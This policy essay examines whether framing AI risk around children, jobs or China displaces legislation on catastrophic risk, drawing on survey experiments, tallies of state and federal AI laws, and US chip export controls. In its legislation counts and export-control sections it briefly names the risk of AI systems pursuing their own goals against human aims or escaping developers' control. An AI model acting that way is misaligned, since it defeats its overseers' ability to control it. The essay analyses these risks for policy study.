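*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

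Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the change in average rating among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
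|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only hint of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people see AI as more capable of everyday harm too. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, similarly concludes that attention to immediate concerns has not decreased as talk of existential risk has spread, and in some cases has grown.

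All of this evidence concerns the reverse of the drift claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether fear of extinction reduces concern about present harms, not whether talk of present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. The two effects could easily differ, because a headline about extinction implies that AI is powerful, which makes smaller harms more believable too. Readers of a headline about biased hiring software learn nothing about whether a system could escape control, and may conclude that AI just works badly.

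Hoes and Gilardi's experiments allow the right comparison, because one group read only about immediate harms and later rated existential risks. The article plots that group's ratings but reports no statistical test of whether they differ from the control group's. The data are public, so another researcher could run the test.

Even that would measure only concern. In a fuller experiment, one group would see a message about chatbots and children, and another would see no message. Both groups would then say whether the government should test frontier models before release. They would also say whether the legislature should first take up a bill on age checks or one on testing, since someone can support both and still put testing second.

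### A message about jobs in three countries

A broad frame could also change what people want governments to do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied this with a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents read a statement about automation and AI attributed to a fictitious politician, and a control group did not.

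The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement combined the two. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 percentage points more likely to give job losses as a reason.

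Respondents' preferred policy, chosen from a list of nine, changed much less clearly. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favoured more than readers of the optimistic one. So a frame about jobs made people want action without firmly settling which policy they wanted. This weakens the premise, at least for voters, that the frame leads to a particular policy, and it leaves whoever drafts the bill room to choose. The list had no option specific to frontier models, and the closest was stricter regulation of big technology companies.

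Battiston and colleagues also tested whether respondents would act, by offering them three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. In the control group, 45 percent said they would sign one, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered that share by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, about 43 percent said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

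Given this gap between intention and action, advocates should be cautious about any ranking of messages based on what people say would move them. More than a quarter of participants in the Social Change Lab's British trial signed a real petition, so whether people act probably depends a great deal on how researchers make the request.

The statements did little to divide people, either. People who began with a favourable view of AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those with an unfavourable view responded more to the optimistic one, which brought the two sides closer. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that set voters apart, had not taken up AI. The survey took place before disputes over data centres became an election issue in America, and its fictitious politician had no party for readers to like or dislike. A real Republican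 or Democrat making the same speech might well have had a different effect.

### Legislators, parties and China

Experiments on the public give only indirect evidence of what legislators will do. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on legislators themselves. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email the offices of about 7,300 American state legislators, sending each office one of six messages at random. Each message told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank. The stories and expert information stressed either economic and international competition or ethical and social effects. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition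 error.

The researchers measured engagement by clicks on links and by registration for and attendance at a webinar. The journal version, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that engagement was 28 percent higher with expert information and 34 percent higher with stories than with the plain email. Messages about competition and ethics did equally well, regardless of party. Leicht's account of policy organisations adding lines about China to suit a Republican administration rests on the assumption that Republicans need such lines, but in 2021 Republican state legislators clicked on the ethical messages just as readily.

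A click is a small commitment, however, and the experiment took place before most legislators had used a chatbot. It also included no message about catastrophe, so it can't show whether stating that concern plainly would have worked as well as the messages tested.

Polls of the public find mild party differences too. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that political ideology did not affect support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. These are correlations, but they suggest that a message may build more support by raising perceived risk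 than by matching the listener's politics.

*The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* (Institute for Family Studies, January 2026) tested rival political statements on American voters. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement accused AI of working to install a rich and powerful elite. On the investor Marc Andreessen's view that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation, 32 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed. Resentment of elites is a frame that people on the left and the right can share, and it points to the companies that frontier oversight would cover.

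Opinion on China does vary with politics. In Engagious's groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. This fear led most of these men to support a binding international agreement, a very demanding policy that could address catastrophic risk. But the same fear can also justify having no rules at home until a treaty exists, which could take a long time.

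The wider public seems willing to accept somewhat slower AI development. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities developed more slowly. Polls on loss of control are less consistent. The same essay cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern fell from 67 to 36 percent over two years, while Trippenbach, who works there, and colleagues describe it as steady at about 60 percent. The two findings presumably rely on different questions, and a campaign that chose its message based on either one could be badly wrong.

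### What advocates should lead with

Advocates read these results differently. Trippenbach's team want to start with harms people already feel and direct the resulting pressure towards structural rules. They argue that the response to suicides linked to chatbots could include safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risk. They concede that a campaign could instead stall at age restrictions or parental controls that pacify the public. The founder who wrote the essay wants the public to supply the pressure and experts to draft the rules, and calls the overlap between rules for current harms and rules for catastrophic risk the least proven part of the case. The claim that policy drifts away from catastrophic risk is about this overlap, which message tests don't measure.

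Others favor stating the extinction concern plainly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

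These people had chosen to come, they already believed the risk was high, and there was no control group. Still, the event suggests that a plain argument can persuade newcomers who give it an evening, whereas Trippenbach's respondents gave each message a few seconds. An advocate who has an hour with a senator is in a position more like the Harvard speaker's. The campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three who talked about catastrophic risk, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, has had less success with street protest. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

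*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, by a PauseAI member, estimates that about half of those who join the group care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. It also admits a real risk of the group becoming simply an anti-AI vehicle. PauseAI responds by keeping its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction. This is one member's estimate of one organisation, but it describes the pressure that the claim of drift predicts.

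Another view is that worries about immediate harm and extinction reinforce each other, so nobody has to choose between them. Gilardi takes this position in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, arguing that public discussion should not be "either-or". The small rise in concern about immediate harm after extinction headlines fits this view, as does Engagious's script. But a law that addresses one worry may not address the other. A rule that slows the development of frontier models would also delay their effects on jobs and children, while an age check on companion chatbots would leave frontier models unchanged. An advocate who relies on this argument therefore has to ask for the kind of rule that covers both.

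### From opinions to laws

Public opinion often has little effect on legislation. The founder's essay cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions over two decades, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy, while organised interests had a considerable effect. The founder thinks public opinion matters more once an issue starts deciding elections. If so, a popular frame matters mostly as a way to make AI an election issue, and gaining a few points on an agreement scale matters very little.

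*Is technology governance changing* (2024) found that public discussion influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when it concerned the economy, and had no special influence on their attention to ethical implications. This is some evidence that the jobs frame helps get policymakers' attention, but it doesn't show whether legislators who respond to worries about jobs will go on to consider oversight of frontier models.

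Policy could also drift away from catastrophic risk without any change in public opinion. Suppose 80 percent of voters want age checks and 80 percent want compulsory audits, both before and after a campaign about children. A survey would find no crowding out, but a legislature with time for one AI bill could still pass the age checks and drop the audits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Engagious's participants could approve of all six policies because nobody asked them to choose only one.

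## What enacted AI laws cover, by count

Legislatures have to choose which subjects to address, and a count of laws shows some of what they chose. Most AI laws deal with something other than catastrophic risk, but that would probably be true even if no advocate had ever used a broadening frame. The totals therefore matter less than details such as which subjects are most common and whether the documents counted are laws or only bills.

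### How the largest count works

The largest collection of AI rules is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built with researchers at Purdue University. It holds laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that address AI "directly and substantively". Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that this excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a federal regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI. Human annotators read each document and choose which of 77 labels fit, and a colleague checks their work. When two separate pairs labelled the same 21 documents, their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but was only 0.43 on the worst label.

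The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the dangers of AI, worked with CSET to map AGORA documents to the risks they cover. In the pilot, described in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score more than 950 documents against 24 risks. A document scores 1 if it never mentions a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3, or "good coverage", if it clearly describes measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. A document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an AI office does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how such an office might fail. The team extended the mapping to more than 1,000 documents in April 2026 and added labels such as legislative status, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*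 (2026).

The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, and picked the model that did best. Only about one in eighteen federal documents mentions AI pursuing its own goals, so six documents taken at random would probably include none. The test therefore provides very little evidence of how well the model recognises the risk that matters most here. A fuller validation was still under way in spring 2026.

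### Which risks the documents cover

Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the most widely covered risks as security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable AI, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI systems, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

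*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the 684 U.S. federal documents, enacted and proposed, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. One document can cover several risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
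| Unreliable AI | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Competitive races among developers or states | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 (6%) | 17 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

Forty documents, about 6 percent, describe real measures against dangerous capabilities, which include deception, help with building weapons, cyberattacks and an AI's ability to spread by itself. Ten documents, or 1.5 percent, describe real measures against AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human aims. These two categories come closest to what safety advocates mean by catastrophic risk.

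The figure for misuse, a category that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, is uncertain. The main table lists 112 mentions and 48 documents with good coverage. But the appendix prints the misuse definition beside the figures for fraud and scams (160 mentions and 62 documents), so either the definitions or the labels were swapped.

The popular subjects get no more mentions than loss of control. Toxic content, the category nearest to child protection, gets as many as AI pursuing its own goals, and jobs get slightly fewer. Most of the federal documents concern whether AI systems are secure and work properly, often in government or the armed forces. So if something has crowded out frontier oversight in Washington, it is more likely to be the government's own use of AI than child protection or jobs.

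The China frame is harder to find in these numbers. The category for competitive races covers the danger that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems. A bill meant only to help America win the race should not count, but the model may have counted it anyway. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tends to credit a document with coverage whenever it contains language about governance. An earlier version of the project's online charts, the *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model misunderstood "governance failure" so badly that nobody should rely on that category's high rank. If the model also overcounts the rarer risks, its count of ten documents on AI pursuing its own goals is more likely to be too high than too low.

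### Laws and bills that never passed

Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and most bills never become law. Among the AGORA documents that the language model classed as binding law, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43 percent were enacted and 46 percent were defunct, with the rest still proposals. Hung and colleagues do not split their figures this way, so we can't tell how many, if any, of the ten federal documents with good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals are in force.

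The best source on enacted federal law alone is *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's data team. It covers 147 documents from laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 are sections of the annual defence authorisation acts, and the other 36 come from 19 laws. AGORA splits long acts into their AI-related parts, so a section ordering a pilot program on aerial refuelling counts as much as an entire statute.

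Most of the 147 laws commission studies, fund research or training, or bring officials and companies together. Very few set requirements for AI systems. Security is the most common risk they address, followed by reliability and then safety. The "safety" label is broad, covering both a review of defences against AI-assisted biological attacks and work to keep military vehicles running without satellite navigation. Human annotators assigned these labels, so the pattern cannot come from the language model applying them too often.

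This weakens the version of the drift claim in which popular laws displace laws on catastrophic risk, because up to March 2025 Congress had imposed hardly any duties on AI developers on any subject. Before then, displacement in Congress could have happened only among failed bills or in hearings and negotiations, which a count of enacted laws leaves out.

### What the states passed

The states have been much busier. AGORA collects their laws only as its staff come across them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, so commercial and academic trackers are a better guide. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. They fall into four groups:

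- 67 laws (46 percent) restrict deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video.
- 27 contain no mandates, and do things like set up a study group.
- 22 place duties only on government bodies that use AI.
- 28 place duties on private developers or users of AI.

Two of the 144 laws (1.4 percent), one in California and one in New York, impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. Almost the same percentage of federal documents cover AI pursuing its own goals well, though the two figures measure different things.

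Chatbots became the most common subject of new state AI laws in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, along with 28 on data centres. Fourteen of the 109 regulate companion chatbots, up from two in all of 2025. Six of the fourteen came from states under full Democratic control and eight from states under full Republican control. States also passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. In the same period, only the Illinois legislature passed a full safety bill for frontier models. Connecticut enacted protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies but nothing else from the California and New York laws.

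Neither tally gives a total for employment laws. *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes states moving from requiring employers to disclose their use of AI to requiring them to audit it for discrimination. These laws protect people from unfair software but don't protect jobs from automation.

Trackers also disagree about what to count. For 2025, Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159 AI laws and MultiState counted 144. The number of child protection laws depends even more on the categories. MultiState puts deepfake laws in their own category, whereas AEI's *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later* groups them with child safety and biometrics. A law against sexual deepfakes of children could therefore count toward the child protection total in one tally but not in another.

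### Whether chatbot laws took the place of frontier laws

Chatbot laws rose from two to fourteen while frontier laws stayed rare, a pattern that looks like displacement but has some evidence against it. The two states that passed chatbot laws in 2025, California and New York, were also the two that passed frontier laws that year. In those states, one subject did not shut out the other, which fits the idea that legislatures can work on several issues in parallel. But both are among the most active states on AI generally, with 38 major actions over the past few years in California and 15 in New York, so they may have more time for both subjects than a legislature that meets for a few months.

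Only a handful of states introduced frontier bills modelled on the California and New York laws in 2026, so most of the fourteen that passed chatbot laws probably had no frontier bill to drop. More than 100 chatbot bills produced 14 laws by July, a success rate below 14 percent. One of the handful of frontier bills passed its legislature, which is no worse a rate, as far as numbers this small can show. Frontier laws may be rare mainly because few legislators propose them. Popular subjects could still be the reason, if sponsors who would have written a frontier bill wrote a chatbot bill instead, but counts of introduced bills can't show whether that happened.

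Federal pressure may also explain the change of subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and named child safety and data centre infrastructure among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway, but that the order may have made them safer choices. A legislator who writes a chatbot bill for this reason is avoiding a lawsuit, regardless of how safety advocates frame AI risk. But the administration may have chosen to leave child safety to the states because it is popular, in which case the framing did matter, through its effect on federal policy rather than on the state's own debate.

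The move away from broad rules also started before the order. By October 2025, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) had already found state lawmakers turning from sweeping frameworks to narrower laws centred on transparency. Broad rules on present harms shrank too, and Brennen describes a near total collapse in 2026 of general protections against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado's 2024 law much reduced. Those protections had little to do with catastrophic risk, so whatever weakened them, perhaps industry lobbying or federal pressure, could also be holding back frontier oversight, even without a change of message.

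### Counting duties instead of laws

A count of laws gives a statute that binds every frontier developer the same weight as one that sets up a study group. Counting duties instead produces a different result. The table uses MultiState's 2025 groups and assumes that the two frontier laws are among the 28 that bind private parties. The numbers of duties per law are invented, except for the frontier laws, which Brennen says have three main duties, to adopt a safety framework, assess critical risks and report serious incidents.

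| Group of laws | Laws | Duties per law | Total duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | 1 | 67 |
| Government use only | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| No mandates | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Other private-sector duties | 26 | 2 | 52 |
| Frontier models | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 144 | | 147 |

Frontier laws account for 2 of the 144 laws (1.4 percent) but 6 of the 147 duties (4.1 percent). If a duty on a frontier developer does ten times as much good as an ordinary one, those six duties count as 60 out of 201, or 30 percent. To reach half of the total, each would have to count as much as 23.5 ordinary duties. People who worry mainly about human extinction would accept that weight more readily than people who worry mainly about fake nude images of teenagers. Weighting laws by criminal penalties would instead raise the share of deepfake laws.

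The same applies to the 684 federal documents. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a narrow document and a major executive action equal weight, and that a detailed text may not work in practice. Counts of laws also leave out what governments do without legislation. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, while opposing state frontier laws, has restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds. This is much stronger frontier oversight than most statutes contain.

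Even a legislature very worried about catastrophe would pass only a few laws about it. One statute can cover every frontier developer in a state, whereas insurers, police reports, fake images and hiring software each tend to get their own. Frontier laws would therefore make up a small share of AI laws whether or not advocates had talked about children or China. A more useful measure is how many states have a frontier law and what it requires. In 2025 the number rose from zero to two, while states passed 67 laws on deepfakes.

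## Export controls on chips and models

Congress had put almost no duties on AI developers by early 2025, but since 2022 the executive branch had been restricting who may buy the chips used to train AI models. Export controls forbid companies to sell certain items abroad, or to particular buyers, without a government licence. The Commerce Department writes the rules for advanced chips. Competition with China has dominated the debate about these rules, though many safety advocates support them too. If a broadening frame can carry concern about catastrophic risk into federal policy, chip controls are a likely place to find it.

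### From the 2022 rule to the H200

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, and of the machines needed to make them. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with the computing power of its leading chip, the H100, but slower connections that kept it within the rule.

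A year later the department closed that gap with a measure called total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400.

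The diffusion framework of January 2025 extended the controls to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China and other states under American arms embargoes remained barred. The framework also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply.

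Sales to China then partly reopened. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, for a 25 percent cut. The H200's processing score is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the 2023 limit. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approving huge chip sales to Chinese companies. But H200 sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

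Officials gave a different reason at almost every step:

| Date | Measure | Official reason | Was catastrophic risk part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | China used them for "advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction" and for human rights abuses | Partly, through weapons |
| January 2025 | Diffusion framework | Powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks and run mass surveillance | Yes, for misuse |
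| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the framework | It "would have stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with countries given second-tier status | No |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to China | American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers | No |

The first two reasons are closer to each other than to the safety movement's main worry, which is that an AI system will escape its developers' control. In 2022 the fear was of the weapons a foreign army could have with better computers. In 2025 it was that AI models themselves could give more people the means to kill on a large scale. The reason for the H200 sales shows that framing the issue around jobs can lead to looser controls as easily as tighter ones.

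Official reasons may not reveal all of a government's motives. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, had worked on catastrophic risks for years and advised the White House on technology until a few months before the 2022 rule. His role suggests that people with safety concerns had access to the officials who dealt with chips, but not that their concerns shaped the rule, since worry about the Chinese military alone would have been reason enough to write it.

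### The chip measures in the defence bill

Many members of Congress now want to take some of these decisions away from the president. They are using the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A similar attempt failed in 2025. The Senate's version of that year's bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before selling to China. Negotiators removed it after the White House reportedly resisted, according to Spiegelstuff (2025), a blog that reposted a report from The Hill.

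The bill for fiscal year 2027 is due to include three measures, which Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres.
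- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

The Blackwell ban changes less than it might seem, because the administration already tries to keep those chips out of China. It would mainly stop a president, for a time, from trading the restriction away. The H200 would still be available case by case.

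The measures reached this point slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the location-tracking bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had got that act into the Senate's defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the other two measures were set to join it. But *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, because Democrats objected to the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason.

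A scandal then helped the chip measures. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. He returned 11 days later. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal. Congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defence package within days. As of 4 December they had not released it, and the measures were not law.

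In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. In the same report, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. The scandal can't explain all of the measures' progress, since the 42–0 vote and the Senate's agreement both came before it. It seems to have won over the last holdouts, as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts for proposals that are ready when an opportunity arises.

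The sponsors talk about China's military and America's lead. In his opening speech at the hearing on 3 December, Scott described a global race that would have a winner and treated American sovereignty as at stake (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to letting the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. Neither senator based their opening argument on catastrophic risk.

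### Whether chip controls make AI safer

A law can reduce a risk that its sponsors never mention, so the safety case for chip controls depends on what the controls do. The first argument is that anyone who can train a frontier model can also train a dangerous one, so keeping chips from some developers reduces the number who could train one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each frontier developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With seven developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^7, or 13.2 percent. If controls keep two Chinese developers out, it falls to 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. But if a fiercer race leads the remaining five to take more risks, and each one's chance rises to 2.8 percent, the total is back to about 13 percent.

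The example also assumes that the two Chinese companies stay out for good. If controls only delay them, they reach the same capability some months later and add their risk then. A delay still helps if researchers use the time to learn how to make such systems safe.

Silicon Ranch concedes that people who agree that fewer actors should control powerful AI can't agree on which ones. It argues that American researchers often assume, without noticing, that the answer is the United States and its allies. The essay also doubts that safety clearly required holding back Chinese frontier models, because the models of the time seemed far from dangerous. That doubt has become harder to defend. By mid-2026 governments were using Anthropic's Mythos model to find security weaknesses in critical systems, and attackers could use such a tool for the same purpose.

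A second argument is that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. If American developers are seven months ahead, they could in principle spend several of those months testing a model before releasing it or building a stronger one, and still be first. But several American developers compete closely, and one that paused alone would probably lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The companies can use the lead this way only if they agree to slow down together or the government requires them to. The chip measures bring about neither, since they place no safety duty on anyone who develops a model in the United States.

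Export controls and frontier oversight work better together. If the US adopts oversight without controls, critics can complain that American companies are testing while China is building. Controls alone would give American companies a lead, but each company has a reason to use it to go faster. Advocates who see controls as a first step are therefore relying on an oversight law that does not exist yet.

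The Chip Security Act's location checks have the most direct connection to a later safety agreement. If governments agree to limit the training of dangerous models, they will need to know where the large collections of chips are. In one proposed check, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in fibre-optic cable are slower, so the true distance is usually shorter. The check can reveal that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Singapore, though it can't pinpoint the building the chip is in.

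A treaty would need more than location tracking, because an inspector who knows where a chip is still can't tell whether it is training a frontier model or running a customer service chatbot. The requirement also covers only chips that leave the country; at the hearing, Warren summed it up as tagging any chip that leaves the United States. A treaty partner would want to check American data centres too, and the bill provides no way to do that.

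Imposing location checks on other countries could also make their governments less willing to accept the checks in a treaty later, if they come to see them as American surveillance. Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders that the location bill would strengthen the perception that American products can't be trusted, according to Roll Call. The groups have a commercial reason to argue this, but China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip.

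On the other hand, chip tracking is starting to appear before the law requires it. Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track the Nvidia chips they rent out, for government audits. Engineers will learn which tracking methods work and which ones smugglers can defeat, and a later agreement could use that knowledge even if trust has to be rebuilt from scratch.

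The researcher Zilan Qian has argued against calling export controls "AI safety". Qian worries that the label will lead Chinese researchers to see safety itself as an American strategy and to cooperate less on problems that both countries share. Silicon Ranch, responding to Qian, accepts that controls make cooperation somewhat harder. But it notes that the work is done by different organisations, since the American government restricts chips while research groups such as METR and Concordia work with Chinese companies on safety. It adds that Chinese developers have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe and don't need Western instruction to act on them.

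Beijing's reaction gives Qian some support. Chow quotes the Chinese embassy's spokesperson urging the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The embassy would probably object to any chip control, whatever Americans called it, so the statement is weak evidence on whether the safety label does extra harm. It does suggest that each new control makes the next negotiation harder.

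The text of the AI Overwatch Act is evidence of whose reasoning shaped it. Silicon Ranch proposes banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous uses. American companies would hold the chips and could see or stop a dangerous training run, while ordinary Chinese AI development continued. Someone who wanted only to reduce catastrophic risk might well choose that arrangement. The defence bill restricts remote access too, which makes sense if the purpose is to keep computing power from a rival, but it gives up a possible means of monitoring how the rival uses that power.

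### How far the controls have slowed Chinese models

All these arguments depend on whether the controls work. The best-known evidence against them is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model of December 2024 came close to the leading American models. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800 chips, with the final run costing about $5.6 million. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and the department restricted it in 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence against the first version of the controls than against the later ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

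The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between about four and fourteen months. China is still competing, so the controls have delayed some frontier developers more than they have reduced the number of them.

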